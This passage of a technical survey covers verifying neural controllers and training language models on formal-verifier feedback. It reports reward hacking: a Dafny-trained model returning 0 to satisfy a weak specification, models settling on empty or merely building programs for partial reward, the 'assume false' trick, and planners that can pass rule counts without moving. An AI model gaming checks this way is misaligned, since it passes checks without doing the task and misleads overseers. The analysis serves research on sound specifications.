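Real motors have limits, so suppose u can't exceed 1 in size. From x = 6, the strongest push moves the system to 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2, further from the goal. At x = 5 the strongest push only holds the system in place, and beyond 5 no controller can reduce V.

If the designer asks for a certificate on the region from −10 to 10, the verifier will therefore return counterexamples forever. Training succeeds easily on the region from −1 to 1, but the certificate then doesn't cover a system that starts at 3. Choosing a region too small for the job is a specification error, and it's easy to overlook in a report that gives only success rates.

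With several state variables, V can also fall while the system leaves the region that the verifier checked. Earlier methods therefore checked a box and certified only the largest set of the form "V(x) below some level" that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give a two-variable example in which every state in a square is safe, but this rule certifies only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the square's area. With six variables, the same rule would certify about 8% of the box.

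Their own condition applies to every state x in the box:

(V falls by the fraction κ and the next state is in the box) or V(x) ≥ ρ

The certified region is the part of the box where V(x) < ρ, which may extend to the edges. States outside it satisfy the condition automatically. With this condition, Yang and colleagues succeeded on a six-variable drone that moves in a vertical plane. When they required V to fall throughout the box, a search always found counterexamples, because the box contained states from which the drone couldn't recover, like the states beyond 5 in the example.

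However, the "or" also allows a V that exceeds ρ at nearly every state to satisfy the condition vacuously nearly everywhere, while certifying almost nothing. To counter this, Yang and colleagues add a loss term that pushes V below ρ at chosen states they want the region to cover.

They also reduced the computation needed for training by running the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training instead of in every round. During training, they look for counterexamples by following the gradient of the violation uphill from many random states. α,β-CROWN encloses the possible outputs of the networks between linear bounds, and splits the box into smaller boxes wherever the bounds are too loose. The final check took 33 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables and 1.1 hours for the drone. They also certified a drone that senses the ground only through six laser rays. Here V is a quadratic formula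 instead of a network, and a second network beside the controller estimates the drone's state. Including the estimation errors, there are eight variables, and verification took 8.9 hours.

### Larger regions with weaker checks

The loop often fails to converge. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, ran several methods five times each with different random seeds. The method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) succeeded in two of five runs on a pendulum with a weak motor and in one of five on a pole balanced on a cart.

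Li and colleagues trace the problem to the initial controller. Unless it already nearly works, counterexamples pile up faster than training can remove them. They therefore add a first stage, based on a theorem of Vladimir Zubov. Each starting state gets a value, calculated by adding up the system's distance from the goal over the whole future run and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1. States from which the system reaches the goal quickly get low values, while those from which it never arrives have an infinite total and get 1. The states with values below 1 are exactly those from which the system reaches the goal.

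The first stage trains V to approximate this function, using states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. Training only on outside states could make the region collapse towards the goal, while training only on inside states would not push it to grow. Random sampling rarely gives a useful mix, since the final region for the cart and pole filled less than 1% of the training box. The box grows during training to include the states that successful runs pass through. The second stage is the ordinary counterexample loop.

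The table compares the regions with those of the 2024 method. Volumes are comparable only within a row. Li and colleagues' method passed the check in the last column in all five runs on every system.

| System | State variables | 2024 method: volume (successful runs) | Li and colleagues: volume | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 (2 of 5) | 1,169 | Proof |
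| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 (1 of 5) | 306 | Proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 50 (4 of 5) | 19,100 | Search for counterexamples |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 45 (4 of 5) | 6.6 million | Search for counterexamples |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Not tested | 1.2 billion | Sampled runs |

The abstract reports a region 150,000 times larger, a figure that comes from the drone in the vertical plane. Li and colleagues proved only that this drone never leaves a smaller set around the goal, and the proof took 58 hours. Yang and colleagues' method, which in their own work led to a full proof for this kind of drone, produced a region of only about 2.3 in the same comparison. The largest region is therefore not the one with the strongest proof. Even when proofs succeed, they take much longer for larger systems. Li and colleagues' extended version of α,β-CROWN took about 4 seconds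 for each two-variable system, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. For the cart and pole, the extended α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

When Li and colleagues removed the first stage, no training run passed any check on the cart and pole or the planar drone. When they removed the counterexample stage, every training run passed the test with sampled trajectories, but none passed the search for counterexamples. The twelve-variable drone also showed this gap, even after full training. More than a million sampled trajectories all reached the goal, but longer searches often still found states where V rises. Those controllers may well work, but they have no certificate to rule out a rare failure between the samples.

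Work from 2026 hasn't removed the limit on system dimension. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) enlarges the certified region without retraining the networks, but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses graphics processors to speed up verification, but reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

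### Random disturbances

If wind pushes the drone around at random, no useful V may fall at every single step. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require it to fall on average. Their certificate guarantees that the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. It has four conditions:

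- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state
- outside the target, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the average of V at the next state is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0

For p = 0.95, V starts at 1 or less and has to reach 20 before the system can be unsafe. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. V also falls by at least ε on average, so it can't stay below 20 forever without the system reaching the target. The system therefore has at least a 0.95 probability of reaching the target before V reaches 20. This bound covers runs of any length, unlike earlier methods that approximate the system with a finite model and accumulate error at each step. It can't give p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because the threshold for V, 1/(1 − p), would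 be infinite.

Žikelić and colleagues trained the controller and V together, both as neural networks, and tested the method on three control tasks. The average in the fourth condition depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances. If real gusts are stronger than assumed, the true probability of success can be lower than p.

### When the equations are wrong

A certificate can also fail without any randomness. Suppose the true system multiplies x by 1.25 instead of 1.2. The controller with k = 0.21 now gives 1.04x, so x grows and the certificate no longer holds. A controller with k = 0.7 still works near the goal, but with pushes limited to 1, it can recover only from states within 4 of the goal instead of 5. From 4.5, even a full push leaves x at about 4.6. Both failures are environment-model errors, which the verifier can't detect.

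Some verifiers introduce such errors themselves. Yang and colleagues note that verifiers based on mixed-integer programming need the equations of motion in piecewise linear form, so for most real systems they check an approximation of those equations.

The usual remedy is to prove the condition for a whole family of systems. If the multiplier could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, k has to lie between 0.3 and 2.1, and the certified region shrinks to states within 3.3 of the goal. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* does this for disturbances whose size has a known bound at each state. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) searches for counterexamples over the system's parameters as well as its states. Its first training stage stops once violations fall below 1% and the stock of counterexamples stops growing, which is a sensible milestone but doesn't prove the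 condition. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) learns a controller from measurements and uses dReal to certify it for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet. In each case, the guarantee still depends on the bound, the parameter range or the data being right.

### Mistakes in the verification code

The theorem behind these certificates assumes that the system stays at the goal after reaching it. A vehicle on a circular path needs constant steering to stay on it. Li and colleagues found that Chang and colleagues' code for this task forced the steering to zero at the goal, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

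The one-dimensional example shows how a check can miss this. Suppose holding x at 0 takes a constant push of 0.1, so the next state is 1.2x + u − 0.1. With u = −0.7x, the system settles at −0.2 instead of 0. But V still falls wherever x is more than 0.2 from the goal, so a verifier that skips every state within 0.3 of the goal accepts the controller. Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues avoid the problem by designing the controller's formula to give the correct push at the goal.

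Yang and colleagues found another error in a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues. For the vertical take-off aircraft, the checker should have skipped only states in which all six variables had absolute values below 0.1. Its code took a minimum instead of a maximum, so it skipped every state in which at least one variable did. This left out 47% of the region, including every state in which the aircraft was level. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could no longer get it to finish training on this system, so the reported success had depended on the error.

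### Rounding errors

A verifier can be wrong even if its code matches the mathematics. Computers round numbers after each operation, but the proofs behind most neural network verifiers assume exact arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's claims, using image classifiers that MIPVerify had declared robust against small changes to given images.

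The attack darkened each image until the verifier only just accepted it, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification. It then added random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept those that brought the network nearer to a mistake. In 82 of 320 cases, this produced a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out.

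The 320 cases came from testing 64 images with each of five ways of computing the same network. The fastest method on a graphics card failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and a plain matrix multiplication on the same card failed in 8. A proof about a network's weights may therefore hold with one software library and fail with another.

Jia and Rinard didn't test controllers, and they searched for these failures deliberately, so 82 in 320 doesn't estimate how often the failures occur by chance. But a training loop also tends to end near the edge of what the verifier accepts, as it did at k = 0.21. A missed counterexample ends training before the controller is correct, whereas a false one only wastes time.

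Jia and Rinard warn that adding a safety margin, such as verifying for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because the error can be much larger in some networks. Verifiers with looser bounds have some margin built in. For example, CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds, proved robustness for 29 of 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, though Jia and Rinard could still construct a network that fooled it too.

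Sounder remedies have their own drawbacks. Exact arithmetic is slow, and its proofs apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Rounding every bound in the cautious direction is faster, but the analysis has to match how the deployed network computes its sums. Networks whose values are restricted to coarse steps can avoid rounding errors altogether, but researchers know less about how to train them.

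Requiring a controller to reduce V by a fixed fraction helps away from the goal, but close to the goal V is so small that the required decrease is almost zero. Li and colleagues therefore exempt a small set, where V(x) ≤ c, from this requirement and prove that every run starting in the certified region enters that set and stays there.

### Replacing forbidden actions

A *shield* enforces a safety rule without changing the policy's weights. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before training, using a temporal-logic safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game against the environment, and the shield allows an action only if the system can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still has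 room to stop.

The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, the rule holds from the first training step, however badly the policy performs. The model of the environment can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do, or the shield may allow a fatal action.

In the one-dimensional example with pushes limited to 1, a shield could keep x within 4.9 of the goal. At x = 4.5, it would allow only pushes between −1 and −0.5. Suppose the policy earns reward for saving energy and proposes no push. That would take x to 5.4, from which no push within the limit can bring it back, so the shield applies −0.5 instead and x moves to 4.9. If training credits this outcome to the policy's proposal, the policy learns that not pushing at 4.5 is safe. If training credits it to the push of −0.5, the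 policy learns about that push but not about the danger of not pushing. A shield that offers only safe actions also leaves the policy ignorant of the danger, since training never includes the results of unsafe actions.

Penalising the policy each time the shield steps in would give it a reason to avoid unsafe proposals, but the penalty is another hand-set number that has to outweigh the energy saved. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents leaving safety to the shield as an advantage, because the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error. Its method generates the shield's model automatically from small grid worlds in which an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer. An agent trained this way may never learn to avoid lava, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Accordingly, Alshiekh and colleagues' definition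 of safe reinforcement learning covers execution as well as learning.

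## A driving planner ranked by a model checker

A counterexample shows where a controller fails, but a training method can discard it and use only the number of rules the controller broke. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) took this approach with a language model that plans driving manoeuvres. A model checker tested each plan against 15 traffic rules, and training favoured the plans that met more of them. The share of rules met rose from 60% to about 90%. But no rule requires the car to make the turn the user requested, and a car that never moves meets 12 of the 15.

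### From written steps to a verdict

The planner is Llama2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Given the task "turn right at traffic light", it writes a numbered list of steps in plain English. Given a second prompt, it rewords the list using ten fixed observations, such as "car from left" and "green traffic light", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. A parser then converts the reworded list into a finite-state controller with one state per step.

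The checker also needs a model of the road. Yang and colleagues built a small model for each type of junction and merged them. Each state is a combination of observations, and each transition is a change that can occur. For example, a traffic light that cycles through three colours needs only three states, because it shows one colour at a time. The model checker, NuSMV, combines the controller with the road model and tests every possible run, from every starting state, against each rule.

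To create training data, Yang and colleagues sampled several answers to each task and compared them in pairs, preferring the answer that met more rules. They trained the planner on about 3,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation. This method uses only which answer ranked higher, so a win by 15 rules to 14 counts the same as a win by 15 to 5. NuSMV also returns a counterexample for each broken rule, but the training doesn't use it.

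### A car that arrives after the last check

Before training, the reworded plan for the right turn was roughly this:

1. Observe the traffic light.
2. If it is green, go straight.
3. Observe whether a car is coming from the left.
4. If there is no car, check for a pedestrian on the right.
5. If there is no pedestrian, turn right.

NuSMV found a run in which the controller breaks the rule against turning right in front of a car from the left. The left side is clear at step 4, but while the controller checks for pedestrians, the light turns red and a car arrives from the left. Step 5 depends only on the pedestrian check, so the controller turns into that car's path. Yang and colleagues argue that a human inspector could hardly catch this case.

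After training, the plan is to observe the light, check for the car and the pedestrian together, and turn right if both checks are clear. This plan passes all 15 rules, none of which requires a stop before the turn. No step after observing the light depends on its colour, so a vehicle following the plan may turn right on red without stopping first. Many countries forbid turning right on red, and US states that allow it generally require drivers to stop first.

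The new plan's safety also depends on how the checker treats time. In the formal definitions, the controller observes and acts in the same step, so no car can arrive in between. But in the NuSMV code in the appendix to *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, the current observation determines the next action, so a car can appear in between. On its own, this code violates the rule about cars from the left even with the new plan. The code may be only a sketch, since it leaves out the environment model, but the delay is realistic because a real car also needs time between looking and turning.

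The left-turn example is more worrying because the trained model's plan passes every rule but no longer includes a check for oncoming cars. The untrained model's plan was to wait for a green left-turn light, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. It failed because the parser made each check a separate step, so the light could change before the turn. The trained model's plan is to turn if the left-turn light is green and stop if it isn't, which checks the light and turns in a single step.

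The second plan passes because the environment model for this junction includes oncoming cars and pedestrians only while the left-turn light isn't green. On a real road, where drivers sometimes run red lights, the first plan may well be safer. This is an error in the environment model, and the plan that depends on it ranks higher. Yang and colleagues mention a more cautious kind of model, in which any combination of observations can follow any other, but it takes much more computation. The second plan would fail under that model, because one rule forbids turning in front of a car from the left even on a green light.

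Both examples suggest that some of the improvement comes from wording. A person following the first left-turn plan would keep watching the light and the traffic. The parsed plan doesn't include this continued watching, so a plan scores higher if it puts every check in the same sentence as the action. Yang and colleagues want the trained model to write steps that are easy to convert, but a higher score could come from better phrasing, better driving, or both.

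### New tasks, old rules

Yang and colleagues saved the model every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) up to epoch 200, and counted how many of 15 rules its plans met. The average rose from about 9 to more than 13, both on training tasks and on validation tasks outside the training data, so the model did more than memorise answers. But the same 15 rules were used to rank the training pairs and grade the validation plans, so the results don't show whether the model would follow other traffic rules or get the car where it should go.

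A second test used Carla, a driving simulator. Yang and colleagues ran controllers from before and after training, recorded what happened, and checked the recordings against five of the rules:

- If there is a pedestrian, eventually stop.
- Don't turn left in front of an oncoming car unless the left-turn light is green.
- Don't go straight unless the traffic light is green.
- At a stop sign, eventually stop.
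- Don't turn right if a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right.

Each of the five rules was met in a larger share of runs after training, which is some evidence that the gains don't depend entirely on the hand-built environment model. However, a parked car also meets all five rules.

### The car that only stops

The full list of 15 rules does include some that require movement:

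| Rules | What they require | Does a car that never moves meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 8 | Eventually stop if there is a pedestrian, a stop sign or a light that isn't green | Yes |
| 2, 3, 5, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15 | Don't turn or go straight in certain situations | Yes |
| 6 | Always choose one of the four actions | Yes |
| 7, 10, 13 | Eventually move after a green light, or at a stop sign with no cars from either side | No |

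The parked car satisfies 12 of the 15 rules, or 80%, compared with 60% for the untrained model. Learning to stay parked would therefore have produced about two-thirds of the reported improvement.

There is no sign that the model learned this. Both of its published plans make the turn, and its average after training is higher than a parked car could get on the merged environment model. But a plan can meet all 15 rules and still ignore the task. Suppose the user asks for a right turn at a traffic light, and the car instead goes straight when the light is green and no pedestrian is in front, and stops otherwise. This car breaks no rule as long as the light keeps changing and the road is sometimes clear.

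An extra rule such as F turn_right ("eventually turn right") would catch it. Yang and colleagues show this rule in a diagram of the method in the 2024 conference version, and the appendix's sample code includes a similar one for left turns. Neither is among the 15 rules used for the results. Those rules are the same for every task, so they can't require a particular turn. This is a specification error, and adding one rule per task would fix it.

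### One point per rule

Counting rules creates a separate problem, because it gives a minor rule the same weight as a serious one. Suppose one car never moves at a junction with a traffic light, and another goes straight on every green light without checking for pedestrians and stops on every red. The first car breaks rules 7 and 10, which both require it to move after a green light. The second car ranks higher because it breaks only rule 14, which forbids going straight when a pedestrian is in front. It meets rule 1, "if there is a pedestrian, eventually stop", because it stops at the next red light, by which time it may have hit the pedestrian.

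Overlap between the rules also affects their weight. The untrained right-turn plan turned on red in front of a car from the left, which breaks rules 5, 9 and 11. That single mistake loses three points, while driving at a pedestrian can lose one. Adding another version of an existing rule therefore gives that rule more weight, perhaps unintentionally.

This is a translation error, and ordering the rules by importance would avoid it, since no number of minor rules could then outweigh a serious one. Censi and colleagues proposed driving "rulebooks" with such priorities in 2019, and Yang and colleagues cite these rulebooks as a possible source of specifications.

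### From the simulator to the road

Yang and colleagues argue that the guarantee carries over to real roads. Their controllers base every decision on visual observations, so they reason that a controller will behave the same way on the road as in the simulator if the vision system is equally accurate in both. A controller that meets the rules in the simulator would then also meet them on the road. To test whether vision is equally accurate in both, they ran an object detector, Grounded SAM, on images from the Carla simulator and on photographs from real driving. At each level of the detector's confidence, they found about the same accuracy in both sets.

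Even if the detector is equally accurate in the simulator and on the road, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof assumes that every observation is correct. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 50 in both places, a controller that relies on it can drive at a pedestrian in either. Equal averages can also hide different errors. The detector might miss a pedestrian for a single frame in the simulator, but for every frame on a dark street. The test also covered finding cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, whereas the rules depend on a light's colour and the direction a car is coming from.

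The guarantee also depends on two conditions unrelated to vision, which comparing detector accuracy doesn't test. Yang and colleagues prove that a verified controller obeys the rules in operation if the environment model includes every change that the real system allows. The left-turn model fails this condition because it has no oncoming cars when the light is green. The check also assumes that every action succeeds, so in the model a car stops as reliably on ice as on a dry road.

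### Robot programs, prompts and a learned checker

Later work from the same group changed the language model's output and training but kept rule compliance as the main measure. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) had a language model write short robot programs and fine-tuned it on those that passed the model checker. They report a 30 percent improvement in the probability that a generated program complies with the rules. Their environment model lets any combination of observations follow any other, so it can't leave out an oncoming car as the left-turn model did.

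However, their method covers only *safety properties*, rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. "Eventually move" isn't a safety property, and neither is the delivery robot's desk rule, so the restriction excludes the three rules that a parked car breaks. In return, the group proves that if programs each satisfy a safety property, they can run one after another without violating it, as long as switching between them doesn't cause a violation.

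Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, left the model's weights alone and revised its prompts. The loss is the share of rules that a plan breaks, and a language model uses the failures to suggest changes to the prompt. After ten rounds, plans met 86% of the rules on test tasks, compared with 97.8% for the 2023 method. But the 2023 method did worse on other robots:

| Robot | 2023 method | Revised prompts |
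|---|---|---|
| Outdoor ground robot | 90% | 90% |
| Indoor delivery robot | 63% | 88% |
| Robot arm | 75% | 85% |

The model trained with the 2023 method had thus learned behavior specific to driving. Yang and colleagues had predicted some overfitting and defended it as a way to get stronger guarantees in one domain.

The abstract of *LAD-VF* calls the share of rules met a "success rate", so readers might think the robots completed that share of their tasks. The arm's only rule is apparently meant to forbid grabbing unless a red block is in view, and an arm that never grabs anything would meet it.

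In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on the verdicts of a learned checker. They used NuSMV to label 400 plans and had a language model judge whether each plan met a rule written in plain English. They then trained a small network to predict whether that judgement agrees with NuSMV's label. The combined checker was right at least 95% of the time on driving tasks, and at least 90% on a legged robot and a drone. Planners trained on its verdicts, either by imitating approved plans or by direct preference optimisation, had compliance rates 10% to 20% above the baselines.

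A checker that is wrong about one plan in ten or twenty can also lead the planner towards the plans it misjudges. The reported compliance rates are less affected by these errors, because NuSMV graded the 160 test samples against handwritten formulas. But those formulas may also contain errors. The printed pedestrian rule is G pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity. By the usual conventions, G applies only to "pedestrian", so the formula means "if a pedestrian is always present, don't drive at the next step". If the pedestrian ever leaves, the rule requires nothing. The formula used in the experiments may have had the missing brackets around the implication.

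*RepV* adds the rule "do not remain stopped if the road is clear", which is meant to catch a car that stays parked. But neither *RepV* nor *LAD-VF* reports how often robots complete their tasks. Both show completed tasks only as demonstrations.

### Plans that have to reach a goal

In classical planning, the specification already includes the task. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes actions by their preconditions and effects, and problems by a starting state and a goal. A validator called VAL accepts a plan only if each action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and the final state meets the goal. A plan that never moves the delivery truck fails unless every parcel is already in the right place.

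Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL's verdicts as a reward. They first trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model, on example plans, and then applied GRPO with three attempts per problem:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan that reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| Valid plan that doesn't reach the goal | +0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |
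| An action's preconditions don't hold | −0.1 |

Reaching the goal thus has its own, much larger reward, and the final evaluation counts only plans that reach it. The smaller rewards can still favour plans that stop short of the goal. If a full attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails a precondition, its average reward is p − 0.1(1 − p). When p is less than about 18%, this is below 0.1, the reward for a harmless plan that stops short. Unreadable output also gets a higher reward than a plan with one impossible action. These incentives probably mattered little here, because the model already wrote well-formed plans before reinforcement learning began.

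After training on example plans alone, the model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from its ten training domains. With the VAL reward, performance levelled off at around 80% after half as many epochs. On 500 problems from two domains not used in training, every version of the model scored 0%. A score that counted only broken preconditions could have hidden this failure, because an empty plan breaks no preconditions.

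Two other works apply planner feedback to models that translate a plain-English task into PDDL. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) started with about 1.7 million pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems and kept the roughly 460,000 whose problems a planner could solve. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), the planner Fast Downward has 60 seconds to solve what the model has written, and its yes-or-no result is also the main measure of success. But here the model writes the goal itself, so if it leaves out half the task, the planner can solve the other half and the attempt still counts as a success.

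## Program writers trained on the Dafny verifier

The driving planner could pass every traffic rule without making the requested turn, because all tasks shared the same rules. In program verification, each task has its own specification, which states what counts as a correct result for every allowed input. Researchers have trained language models on the verdicts of the Dafny verifier, and the trained models write far more programs that pass. But a program can pass a weak specification without doing what the task asks. In one task, the specification only required a result that wasn't negative, and the model earned full reward by returning 0.

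### What Dafny proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A *precondition*, marked "requires", states what must be true when a piece of code starts. A *postcondition*, marked "ensures", states what must be true when it finishes. The verifier tries to prove that the postconditions hold for every input that meets the preconditions, whereas a test suite checks only some inputs.

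The following program, adapted from an example by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, searches an array a for a number x:

```
method FirstPosition(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures 0 <= i && i <= a.Length                   // postcondition 1
  ensures i < a.Length ==> x == a[i]                // postcondition 2
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> x != a[j]      // postcondition 3
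{
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length && a[i] != x
    invariant 0 <= i && i <= a.Length               // invariant 1
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> x != a[j]  // invariant 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The result i is the position of the first x, or the length of the array if x doesn't occur. The postconditions require that i lies between 0 and the length, that the element at i is x if i is below the length, and that no earlier element is x. There is no precondition, so the program has to work on every array. Binary search is faster, but it would need a precondition that the array is sorted.

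Dafny can't run the loop on every possible array. Instead, the programmer supplies *loop invariants*, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny then generates *proof obligations*, the logical statements it must prove before it accepts the program, and hands them to an automatic solver. For this program they include:

- Both invariants hold at the start, when i is 0.
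- Every pass preserves them. The loop only moves on if a[i] isn't x, so afterwards there is still no x before position i.
- The postconditions hold when the loop ends. Either i has reached the length, which makes the second postcondition's condition false, or a[i] is x, which makes its conclusion true. The third postcondition follows from the second invariant.
- The program never reads outside the array.
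- The loop ends eventually, because the distance from i to the end of the array shrinks on every pass.

If the programmer leaves out the second invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though the code is correct. The solver only knows what the invariants state about earlier passes, so it can't prove the third postcondition. A language model that writes Dafny therefore has to find good invariants as well as good code, although the solver does most of the remaining proof work. (In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself.)

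Leaving out the third postcondition causes the opposite problem. The one-line program `i := a.Length` would pass without reading any of the array's elements. It satisfies the second postcondition vacuously, because its result is never below the array's length.

### Full reward for returning zero

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems translated into Dafny. There were 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. Each had an English description, a specification and an empty method to fill in. The model wrote eight programs per training task, and a variant of GRPO compared their rewards:

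| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Dafny builds and verifies the program | 1 |
| The program builds but doesn't verify | 0.1 |
| The program doesn't build | 0 |
| The program changes the specification or disables the check | 0 |

The command "assume false" can disable the check, because Dafny accepts an assumed statement without proof, and anything can be proved from a false statement.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. By the end of training it had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had reached 0.752, a sign of overfitting. These averages include partial reward for programs that built but didn't verify, so they aren't pass rates. At the peak, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified, depending on how many of the others built. The 0.022 before training could have come entirely from programs that built but didn't verify.

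To find out what the model had learned, Tan read the programs that the training system had logged at each checkpoint for five validation tasks. Two of the tasks had revealing specifications.

The first task was about packing cowbells into boxes. Its only postcondition was result >= 0, and the model's whole program was result := 0. Dafny correctly accepted this program even though it doesn't solve the packing problem, so the error is in the specification.

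In the second task, the program had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The specification defined a helper function with the formula a × b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program just called the helper. The user gets the right answer, so the specification describes the task adequately, but it is a poor training exercise because Tan wanted the model to work out the formula. Dafny's "ghost" keyword would have kept the helper out of the running code, but the model could still have copied the formula.

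Neither program set off the checks against cheating, since neither changed the specification or used a forbidden command. Both would also pass Tan's stricter measure of success, which has the same two requirements. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the rise in reward came from such shortcuts.

The partial reward also created a weaker incentive to write templates that reliably build, and Tan found that the model converged on them. Such a template receives a reward of 0.1. A more ambitious program that verifies with probability p, and otherwise fails to build, receives p on average, so the template gets the higher reward when p is below 10%. This is a translation error, though a small one once a fair share of the model's programs verify.

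### Better tasks, less to learn from

Tan next tried to remove the bad tasks. He or she started with all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, the source of the first set, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to score each from 0 to 3 on how hard it was, how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks with a faithful specification, some difficulty and little leakage.

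The filter kept only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection used in the first experiment. Not all of the other 481 had bad specifications, since the filter also removed tasks that were too easy, and a language model can misjudge a specification. But the original training set clearly contained many tasks that a model could pass without learning much.

Training on the filtered tasks went much worse. The validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. A model whose programs always built but never verified would get a reward of 0.1, so the model could have scored 0.097 without producing any verified programs.

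The new tasks were also harder and required a new answer format, so the gap between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure the amount of hacking in the first run.

Filtering out the easy shortcuts made the reward more meaningful, but it also left the model with fewer tasks it could learn from. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns only from mixed groups, in which some answers pass and others fail. If each of eight answers passes independently with probability p, Tan gives the chance of a mixed group as 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% for p = 0.5, 15% for p = 0.02 and 2% for p = 0.003. Tan suggests choosing tasks that the current model solves some of the time, while still excluding those with weak specifications.

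### Four attempts per task

In a third experiment, Tan used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and allowed it up to four attempts at each filtered task. After a failed attempt, Tan showed the model the task, its latest program and Dafny's error messages. Success on the first attempt received a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, down to about 0.42 on the fourth. Changing the specification or disabling the check now carried a penalty of 0.5.

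Multi-turn training raised the share of tasks that the 30B model solved within four attempts from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract reports a smaller gain, saying that the training "improves the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%", but the 9.7% is the final average reward of the 7B model, with one attempt per task and partial credit for building. Neither comparison shows that several attempts work better than one. Tan acknowledges in the discussion that the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed between the 7B and 30B experiments.

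The model hardly ever used the error messages successfully. Of 320 logged validation runs, 87 produced a verified program on the first attempt. Only 3 of the 233 runs that began with a failure ended with a verified program.

In the training logs, more than half of the runs that began with a failure (293 of 558) collapsed into empty or nearly empty programs. In one, the model first wrote a sensible loop with an invariant that Dafny couldn't prove, then submitted almost nothing three times in a row. An empty program that built still earned a reward of 0.1, which may have encouraged this. In one of the rare successful repairs, the program had to find the largest element of an array. On its fourth attempt, the model replaced a vague invariant with two precise ones, stating that the current maximum occurs among the elements checked so far and that none of those elements exceeds it.

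### Credit for part of a proof

When Dafny rejects a program, it reports which obligations it couldn't prove. Ma and colleagues turned these reports into a more detailed reward. They trained models with up to 35 billion parameters that can check, run and revise a program over as many as 20 turns. There are two kinds of task. In *annotation repair*, the model gets a specification with a correct program and has to supply the invariants and other proof hints. In *code generation*, it gets only the specification and has to write both the program and the hints.

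Before each attempt, the system counts the task's obligations in five categories: postconditions, preconditions of methods the program calls, safety (such as staying inside an array), loop invariants and termination. If a category has N obligations and Dafny reports e failures, the model's share for that category is (N − e)/N, or 0 if e is larger than N. The *obligation ratio* Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that occur in the task. For code generation, the weights are 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for invariants and termination.

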